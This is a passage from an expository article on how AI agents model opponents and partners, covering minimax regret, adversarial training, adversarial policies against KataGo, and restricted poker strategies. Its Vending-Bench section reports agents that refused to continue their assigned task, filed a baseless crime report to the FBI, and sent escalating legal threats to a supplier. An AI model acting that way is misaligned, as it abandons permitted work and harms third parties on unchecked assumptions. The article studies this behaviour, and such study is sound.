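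They conclude that a defender which overestimates its attacker will overreact to false alarms. The frequencies fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they do not distinguish restored computers that were infected from those that were clean. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a false belief about the attacker from the effect of harder training. A defender that loses most of its practice games has few examples of winning to learn from, and might have performed badly even if its model of the attacker had been right.

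The attacker with the least knowledge did very well against the pessimistic defender, better than the fully informed attacker that defender had prepared for. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for preparing for the worst. A complete minimax search would not allow it, because its guarantee covers every opponent, including weak ones. A program that has only practised against a strong opponent has no such guarantee, because it has learned to handle the situations that opponent created, and a weaker opponent may create different ones. However, both defenders did well against the scripted attacker, so the pessimistic one could handle at least one attacker it had not trained against.

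### Practice partners that refuse to cooperate

Training can introduce the worst-case assumption even when the agent's planning does not include it. In adversarial training, the designer pairs an agent with an adversary that is rewarded for lowering the agent's score. The adversary finds weaknesses and the agent learns to fix them. This works in zero-sum games because any real opponent would also want to lower the agent's score. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, so the adversary can lower the agent's score only by lowering its own. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage.

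A small game illustrates the problem. The agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. C goes well with A, D goes well with B, and E gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. An adversarial partner always plays E, so the agent scores −1 with either choice and learns nothing about A or B.

To remedy this, Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one policy the agent could play. This rules out E, which is never a best response. The adversary can still play D against an agent that always chooses A, and the agent can learn from that because it would do better by choosing B more often. The agent ends up mixing A and B evenly, which gives it an average score of at least 0.5 with any rational partner. To enforce the restriction, the researchers give the adversary a separate training partner, called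 a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator steers it towards behaviour that works badly for the agent.

The researchers tested the idea in a game where two players collect coins and score when their coins match in colour. The table shows average scores, where a match scores 1. One attacking partner tries to minimise the agent's score. The other tries to maximise the agent's regret, by being a partner with whom a different player would have done well. Both partners have to be rational.

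| How the agent was trained | Score in training | With a score-minimising partner | With a regret-maximising partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a copy of itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With an unrestricted adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The agent trained with an unrestricted adversary failed completely, even with partners who were willing to play. Its adversary had learned to collect no coins, and every agent scores zero against such a partner. The last row supports limited pessimism. Training with a rational adversary lowered the agent's score in training compared with self-play, but made it far less vulnerable to partners with unfamiliar habits. Lauffer and colleagues cannot prove that training always ends in rational behaviour, and because their method excludes saboteurs, the agent is unprepared if it meets one.

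Sabotage can also appear in the agents that a designer keeps. Some training methods try to produce varied strategies by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with everyone else's. In Overcooked, a game about cooking together in a small kitchen, agents trained this way scored 220 to 240 points with their own partners and about 2 with others. The scores with others were low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the other player could not serve any dishes, not because they had found incompatible ways of cooking, as the scores suggested. With the rationality restriction, the agents scored 240 with both kinds of partner. The designers' chosen reward caused the blocking, and correcting the agents' beliefs about their partners would not have removed it.

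### A routine fee taken for a crime

Agents built on language models sometimes assume that they face a hostile opponent, even though nobody gave them that opponent model. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had such agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order stock by e-mail, set prices and ask an assistant program to fill the machine.

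In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, the model assumed that its order had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery day. The goods were still on their way, and the assistant reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. The model also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days of not paying the fee. It announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee continued to appear, it called the charges "unauthorized" and then addressed a report of an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When reminded to continue its work, it refused, although it still had $476, and put the stolen amount at $24, which is twelve days' fees.

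A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly concluded that its supplier had kept its money without sending the goods. It had paid for an order and checked its stock once before the products arrived. It then wrote to the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for legal action from thirty days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

Both models assumed the worst because they had started from a mistake about the facts, not because a rule told them to. Given that mistake, hostility seemed to explain what they saw, since a fee on a closed account does look like theft and an order that never arrives does look like fraud. Because neither model checked its first mistake, every further fee and unsatisfactory reply seemed to confirm the accusation. Checking the stock again later in the day would have corrected the mistake.

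Other runs that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same confusion about deliveries but developed differently. OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, claiming to be almost out of money with about half its starting balance left. In another poor run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed the machine's location. Suspicion was one of several responses to failure, and five runs per model are too few to show how common it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest average result in the study, $2,218 compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. All these models are several generations old, so the runs are better evidence of how a false accusation can develop than of how often current agents make one.

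According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine. An agent in the Arena has rivals who profit at its expense, so some wariness would be justified. In the original runs, the agent had no such reason to be wary of the daily fee or the supplier.

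## Assuming ordinary behaviour when it is not true

The opposite error is to expect ordinary behaviour from someone who does not behave that way. An agent may assume that others are random, honest, sensible or similar to itself. This is close enough to the truth in most encounters, so a designer who looks only at average results can miss the error for a long time.

### How averaging hides a rare disaster

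Suppose an agent can take a sure 3 points or make a move to which the opponent has ten possible replies. Nine replies give the agent 10 points and one gives it −50. If the agent assumes that all ten are equally likely, it gives the −50 a weight of one tenth and values the move at (9 × 10 − 50) / 10 = 4 points, so it makes the move. A hostile opponent always picks the reply that gives −50, which leaves the agent 53 points worse off than if it had taken the sure 3.

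Adding harmless replies makes the same trap look safer. With 99 good replies and one bad one, the average rises to 9.4, but a hostile opponent can still choose the −50. If the disaster requires two particular replies in a row, each out of 100, the agent gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The expectimax Pac-Man that died in four of five games against an adversarial ghost made this kind of error.

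An agent with accurate statistics about an opponent can still lose if the opponent changes strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has chosen rock in 40% of past rounds and paper and scissors in 30% each. The best reply to those frequencies is to play paper every time, which gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses a full point per round. Choosing each move with equal probability would have averaged zero against any opponent.

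*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) also uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why a predictable policy is dangerous when other agents can respond to it. The paper distinguishes two kinds of learning program. Best-response learners look for the policy that does best against the others' behaviour. Equilibrium learners look for a set of policies in which each is a best reply to the rest, and what they learn does not depend on how the others play. In this game, an equilibrium learner gives up the 0.1 points but cannot lose the full point.

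### Why a stronger planner can make it worse

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that option is more likely than the others to be overrated. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 25 on average. It would be about 15 with 10 actions and about 39 with 10,000, so the agent expects more as it compares more actions, even though the action it picks is always worth 0.

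A false average-case assumption does more damage than random noise because its errors are all in the same direction. When the opponent is hostile, the planner overrates actions that allow a harmful reply and correctly rates those that don't, so it favours positions where the opponent can do the most harm. This can happen even if the model is accurate for nearly every position, because the planner's search favours the few that the model overrates.

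### When dishonest people choose whom to deal with

Assuming average behaviour also misleads an agent when the people it meets are not a fair sample. Suppose a purchasing program pays $100 in advance for goods it can resell for $150, so it gains $50 if the goods arrive and loses $100 if they don't. If 2% of sellers are dishonest, its expected profit is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = $47 per order. It makes a loss only if more than a third of its orders go to dishonest sellers, which seems a wide margin of safety.

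Suppose there are 1,000 sellers. The 980 honest ones each send the program one offer a month, while the 20 dishonest ones each send 25. The program receives 980 honest offers and 500 dishonest ones, so 34% of its offers are fraudulent. If it accepts offers at random, it loses about 68 cents per order. The 2% figure is the share of sellers who are dishonest, and it badly underestimates the share of offers that are fraudulent. Once the dishonest sellers learn that this buyer pays in advance, they have a reason to send it even more offers.

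Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect of a similar mistake on a spam filter. The filter used naive Bayes, a standard method that judges a message by how often its words occur in spam and in legitimate mail. Like most machine learning systems, it relies on new data coming from the same distribution as its training data. The researchers then let the spammer add one word to each message, chosen because it was common in legitimate mail but not in spam.

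Adding a single word to spam lowered the filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, although the effect varied widely over 100 repetitions of the test. The filter counted the word as evidence that a message was legitimate because spammers had previously had no reason to use it. Rios Insua and colleagues describe the same pattern in fraud detection, where criminals who discover that a huge transfer attracts attention start making several small ones.

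### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

An agent that trains against a copy of itself can still be vulnerable to this kind of surprise, even though the copy is always trying to win. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when it was first attacked, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead.

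During self-play, KataGo predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. Unlike expectimax Pac-Man, which assumes that the ghosts move randomly, KataGo assumes a strong opponent who is trying to win, but also one who plays as KataGo would. Because both players in its training games are copies of KataGo, the program has little opportunity to learn how to judge positions that its own play rarely produces.

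Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had a good model of its opponent, while KataGo had no good model of the attacker.

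Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on a technicality in the scoring rules used for computer Go. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attacker completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

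The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

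The wrong opponent model only partly explains KataGo's losses. KataGo also misjudged the positions themselves, as Pac-Man programs do when they have a poor evaluation function. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. A complete minimax search would find the capture in advance, but Go is far too large for one.

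The two explanations are connected, however, because KataGo learned to evaluate positions from games between copies of itself. Its assumption about opponents therefore probably affected how it evaluated positions as well as how it predicted the next move.

### Defences that work until the next attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against this version, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing a ring.

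Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's method with more training. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the researchers alternated between training the program to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new program. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness.

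The table shows how often attackers won. Two of its figures, both for the December 2023 version, come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the same experiments.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
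| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program in the table still lost a substantial share of its games to an attacker trained against it. The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers trained a new or improved attacker for each program and gave some attackers more training than others. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

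The arms race shows most clearly that training against known attackers can make a program harder to beat without removing its weakness. With enough search, the final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program. This attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

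Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu noted that this was true of both the new attacker and the one that beat the transformer. Human players find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one to the next. One attacker found a new method, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

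Since programs with two different types of network share the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes it. They have not shown this directly, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attacks. They found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make the defence practical. The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, and the win rates apply only to the versions in the table.

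### Partners who do not play like copies

A program trained with copies of itself can also fail when nobody is trying to beat it. In the version of the cooking game Overcooked that researchers commonly use, two cooks with a shared score put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and then dish up and serve it. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), two players who try to enter the same square at the same time both stay where they are.

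This rule can cause trouble when two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle. Suppose they score 10 if they walk round the counter in the same direction, and 0 if they walk in opposite directions and block each other. An agent that practises with a copy of itself may settle on clockwise and always score 10. With a person who is equally likely to go either way, it will average 5, and with one who always goes anticlockwise, it will score 0. Practice with the copy cannot reveal the problem, because either direction scores 10 when both agents choose it.

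*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) tested the idea in Overcooked. Some agents trained with copies of themselves and others with a population of agents. Both kinds did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a simple model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents designed for people did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner did.

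The researchers repeated the comparison with a planning program, which benefited from a model of its partner only when given the exact model it would play with. This limits how much a designer can gain from replacing the assumption "my partner is like me" with "my partner is an average person", because the second assumption can be wrong too.

Training an agent with a cooperative copy of itself provides no guaranteed minimum score like the one minimax provides. Let U(a, b) be the agent's score when it follows policy a and its partner follows policy b. Successful training finds a pair of policies, a* and b*, for which U(a*, b*) is high. If that pair is the best possible, U(a*, b) cannot exceed U(a*, b*) for any partner policy b, but training does not prevent it from being as low as the game allows.

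The other extreme is no safer, since agents trained with partners who refuse to cooperate can learn nothing. A common compromise is to train the agent with a varied pool of partners, but the pool may still include no one like the person the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The person wanted to make tomato soup, but the agent ignored this and added onions, producing mixed soups that scored nothing. Its training partners had cooked in different ways, but all had tried to make the highest-scoring soup. The pool contained no partner who simply preferred tomatoes, so it was misspecified in the sense that applies to learning agents.

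Agents with more varied training can work well with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested several agents with human players in a kitchen with a ring-shaped path. Players averaged 3.25 when their partner was an expert human. Only one agent, CoMeDi, which had trained with a range of conventions, did better (p = 0.045, just under the usual 5% threshold). Of 5,000 situations CoMeDi encountered with people in this kitchen, 2,349 (about 47%) matched one particular convention with a probability above one half. No single convention fitted the rest that well, so recognising a convention and following it can probably explain only part of the agent's success.

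The harm from a wrong partner model also depends on the kitchen's layout. *BCR-DRL* (2024) compares three layouts. The first is so cramped that the players have to avoid bumping into each other, the second has a central obstacle to walk around, and the third gives each player a separate area with different access to the ingredients. In the third, the partner cannot block the agent's path, but the two still have to agree on who does what.

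### Language models expect people to be more rational than they are

Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect them to model ordinary human behaviour well. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking five models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles. A typical problem offers a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The test used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

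When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the highest average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. People often prefer a certain gain to a slightly better gamble, and a model that assumes they maximise the average payoff will get such cases wrong. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what humans actually chose.

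Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisy rather than rational, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes appeared to ignore the stated probabilities. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, even though it also made the model overestimate how rational people are.

One possible objection is that the main test asked for a single choice although people were often divided, so a model that always named the majority's choice correctly would still look more consistent than the group. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, they found the same pattern, with slightly lower correlations with the average-payoff rule. They did not ask people to make the same predictions. Earlier psychological research suggests that people also overestimate how rational others are, so the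 models may share this error with the humans whose writing they learned from.

Newer models may still have this problem. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with psychology and economics experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The experiments recorded the models' own answers, not their predictions of other people. But a model that predicts people by working out what it would do itself would make mistakes in belief tasks wherever people are biased.

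### Guessing what a crowd will guess

Predicting other people matters more when one's own best move depends on theirs. In one classic experiment, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as half. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 25. If everyone worked this out and picked 25, the best guess would be about 12.5, and so on down to 0. A player guesses too high by reasoning too few steps, or too low by assuming the others reason more steps than they do.

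Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play 16 versions of this game and collected 50 answers per model for each version. They described the opponents to each model and compared its guesses with those of real people in earlier experiments. An HSE University press release about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing.

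The data only partly support that description. The models usually guessed lower than people did, but anyone trying to win should do the same, because the winning number is a fraction of the human average. The table adds the approximate winning number for four of the 18-player games, which is the human average multiplied by the game's fraction.

| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
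|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 average guesses, 11 were below the winning number and 9 were above it. Only Llama was too low in all four games, and by a wide margin in three of them. GPT-4o was too high in three games, which suggests it expected its opponents to be less sophisticated than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 came within about one point of the winning number in two games.

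The guesses are harder to interpret because each model was told in its instructions that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that took this literally would have tried to guess as a first-year student would, rather than to beat first-year students. If the models did this, guesses below the human average do show that they overestimated people.

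The models show a different weakness in the two-player version. When the fraction is below one, the lower of the two numbers always wins, so a player who guesses 0 can never lose and needs no opponent model. The models tried to predict their opponents anyway, and their average guesses against first-year students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0.

### Using a correct opponent model and finding one

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a simpler game to separate forming a belief about an opponent from acting on it, two skills that such experiments usually mix. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and otherwise the hider does. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could calculate each one's exact beliefs and its probability of making each choice.

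GPT-5.4 used a correct opponent model well when given one. Across 54 decisions in six recorded matches, it chose the best reply 66.7% of the time on its own and 96.3% of the time when the researchers told it what the opponent believed. It was much worse at inferring those beliefs from the opponent's moves. In a separate test of 24 matches, its reported beliefs had an average squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always answering 50%. Asking it to state the opponent's belief first did not clearly improve its prediction of the next move.

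The model's scores alone would not have revealed this. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing, its score as hider against one of the more sophisticated programs rose by an average of 9 points per match. It did not clearly improve as seeker. A designer who saw only the hider's results could easily conclude that the model had learned to understand its opponent. The opponents were algorithms rather than people, and each test covered at most a few dozen matches, so the results may not hold in negotiations or markets.

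## Decision rules between the worst case and the average case

An agent that does not know whether its opponent is hostile or random can choose an action that does fairly well against both. Suppose the tree with the actions Safe and Risky has a third action, Hedge, which leads to a payoff of 2 or 8. Hedge earns 2 against a hostile opponent and an average of 5 against a random one. If the agent knew which opponent it faced, it would do better with Safe against a hostile one and Risky against a random one, but Hedge comes close to the best action in both cases.

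| Action | Payoff, hostile opponent | Payoff, random opponent | Regret, hostile | Regret, random | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Risky | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hedge | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin compares the worst payoffs (3, 0 and 2) and picks Safe. Expectimax with a random opponent model picks Risky. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is Hedge, because it earns only one point less than the best action whichever opponent the agent faces. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a discussion of Wald's book.

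An agent that can estimate the probability that its opponent is hostile can choose the action with the highest expected payoff, without a special rule. If the opponent is hostile with probability e and otherwise random, the expected payoff is 3.5 − 0.5e for Safe, 6 − 6e for Risky and 5 − 3e for Hedge. Risky is best when e is below 1/3, Hedge when e is between 1/3 and 0.6, and Safe above that. Minimax regret picks Hedge without any estimate of e. Hedge averages 0.7 points less than Risky if e is 0.1, and 0.75 less than Safe if e is 0.9.

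### How the list of possibilities changes the choice

Regret compares an action with the best alternative, so adding an alternative can change it. Suppose the agent can also choose Gamble, which earns −10 against a hostile opponent and 10 against a random one. The best payoff against a random opponent rises from 6 to 10, and the largest regrets become 6.5 for Safe, 4 for Risky, 5 for Hedge and 13 for Gamble. Adding Gamble therefore makes minimax regret select Risky instead of Hedge, even though it does not select Gamble itself. Maximin and expectimax rank the original three actions as before. Minimax regret violates one of the axioms Milnor used to compare decision rules, which forbids such reversals.

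A defender of the rule could reply that adding Gamble changes the situation, because missing 10 points is worse than missing 6. This reasonably describes how people feel about missed chances, but it is less convincing as a reason for a machine to take more risk against a possible enemy, particularly when the designer could have left Gamble off the list.

Minimax regret also depends on which environments the designer lists. Against a friendly opponent, Safe earns 4, Risky 12 and Hedge 8. If the designer adds this opponent to the original table, the largest regrets are 8 for Safe, 3 for Risky and 4 for Hedge, so minimax regret again picks Risky. Maximin still picks Safe, because the friendly opponent is not the worst case for any of the three actions.

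Averaging has a similar weakness, because the result can depend on how the designer divides up the opponent types. With equal weight on "hostile" and "random", Hedge has the best average, 3.5. If the designer splits the hostile opponent into two kinds that behave identically and again weights every entry equally, the probability of hostility rises to 2/3 and Safe becomes the best choice. Duplicate entries don't affect minimax regret, because the largest regret in a row stays the same however often it appears.

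### Trusting a model up to a limit

An agent may have a good model of its opponent and still want protection in case the model fails. In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a rule for this situation in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The decision maker considers only actions whose worst case stays within a set limit, then chooses the one with the best average outcome under a prior. Statisticians call the result a restricted Bayes solution.

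Suppose an agent is sure that its opponent is random, but its designer requires a payoff of at least 1 against a hostile one. This floor rules out Risky. The agent then picks Hedge over Safe because Hedge averages 5 against a random opponent and Safe averages 3.5. With a floor of 2.5, it would have to pick Safe. If the floor of 1 applies to the average payoff and the agent may randomize, it can do better by choosing Risky and Hedge with equal probability, which earns an average of 1 against a hostile opponent and 5.5 against a random one.

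The designer can also have the agent maximise a weighted sum of its payoff under the model and its worst payoff, instead of setting a floor. With a weight of 0.4 on the worst case, the three actions score 3.3, 3.6 and 3.8, so the agent picks Hedge. An ordinary expectimax agent gets the same scores if it assigns probability 0.4 to the opponent being hostile.

An agent that limits its risk can still keep much of its gain against the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock. Always playing paper gains 0.1 points per round if the opponent matches the model, but risks losing a full point per round if it doesn't. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third gains about 0.067 points per round against the model, and loses at most one third of a point per round on average against any opponent. This keeps two thirds of the gain at one third of the risk. Mixing the all-paper policy with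 equal play of the three moves would keep only one third of the gain at the same risk.

### Exploiting a poker player without becoming exploitable

Poker programmers face this trade-off on a much larger scale. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent but wins little from weak ones, while a strategy aimed at one player's mistakes can lose heavily to another. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) measured both effects in limit Texas hold'em. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling watched a program play, typically for five million hands, and recorded how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. They then computed the best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game.

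To make the response less fragile, they changed the game so that the opponent follows the recorded model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In the Safe, Risky and Hedge table, p corresponds to 1 − e, so Hedge is the restricted Nash response when p is between 0.4 and 2/3.

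Johanson and colleagues proved that this method gives the same kind of solution as a floor. A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game, which an equilibrium strategy secures on average, minus what the strategy earns against its most damaging opponent. Among strategies no more exploitable than the restricted response, none earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Any such strategy earns at least as much as the restricted response against the hostile part of the modified opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is already the best reply to the modified opponent.

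The researchers then set p so that each response would be exploitable by about 100 units. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 units. The table gives each response's winnings in the full game against the opponent it targets, and its average over all eight programs in the tournament.

| Opponent modelled | Best response, against that opponent | Best response, average | Restricted response, against that opponent | Restricted response, average | Equilibrium program, against that opponent |
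|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best responses win a lot from their targets but lose to most other opponents. A60 is a very weak program, yet every best response that targeted a different program lost to it. Even a slightly wrong model reduces the winnings. S1239 and S1399 use the same method and differ only in how long it ran, but the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106. With restricted responses, these figures were 105 and 111. The restriction apparently limits the agent to exploiting weaknesses that the two programs share.

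The advantage over the equilibrium program is less clear. Only four of the seven restricted responses beat its average of 56, and all seven lost to it head-to-head, by 11 to 45 units. A designer who doesn't know which opponent the agent will face therefore gains little from a restricted response to an arbitrarily chosen opponent. The method is worth using if the model has a fair chance of being roughly right, or if the agent can switch between several responses during play. Johanson and colleagues tested switching with an algorithm that chose among four responses according to their results so far. Against two competition programs that none of the four had targeted, the set of restricted responses won more than the equilibrium program did, while the set of best responses played poorly.

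*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) deals with games that have more than two players or in which the players' interests partly coincide. It gives each opponent its own probability of following its model and assumes that the opponent otherwise plays a best response. Unlike paranoid search, it doesn't assume that the opponents are allied.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response risks some loss in exchange for extra winnings. In a repeated game, an agent can sometimes exploit its opponent without any expected loss over the whole match, using a method from Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012). According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running count of the opponent's "gifts", and the pair disproved an earlier conjecture that exploitation always puts the value of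 the game at risk.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for a point a round, and a player may also pass, which forfeits a point to the opponent. The agent starts by playing the three moves with equal probability, which earns zero on average against any opponent who never passes. If the opponent passes, the agent gains a point that it would not have gained against good play. It can then play paper for one round, hoping to meet rock, because it can lose at most the point it just gained. Its expected total for the match is still at least zero.

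A lucky win does not count as a gift. An agent that plays the three moves equally often will win a third of the rounds against any opponent who never passes, and if it risked the gains from each win on trying to exploit the opponent, a clever opponent could make it lose on average. The method therefore cannot safely exploit anyone in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, even a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, because the agent's equal mixture earns an average of zero against every move.

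Researchers still disagree about what such a guarantee should cover. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that methods that balance safety against exploitation may deliver neither reliably, and proposes a different definition of safety for agents that adapt during play. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent uses the opponent's observed frequencies to propose a response, then computes that response's worst case in the original game before playing it. The check is exact, but it is only possible in games small enough to solve completely.

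### Training in hard but solvable environments

Designers also choose between the average and worst cases when they select an agent's training environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) compare three ways of generating these environments and link each to a decision rule. Choosing environments at random corresponds to Laplace's equal weights, choosing those where the agent scores worst corresponds to Wald's maximin, and choosing those with the highest regret corresponds to Savage's rule.

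The main example is an agent that has to find a goal in a grid while seeing only the few squares around it. Random placement scatters the walls, so the agent rarely meets anything like a maze and can often walk almost straight to the goal. An adversary designed to make the agent fail can wall the goal in, which is easier than building a difficult maze. The agent then scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing, like the agent whose practice partner in the coin game collected no coins.

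The researchers' own method, PAIRED, adds a second learner. The agent they want to train is the protagonist, and the second learner, the antagonist, is on the adversary's side. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the resulting maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
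4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

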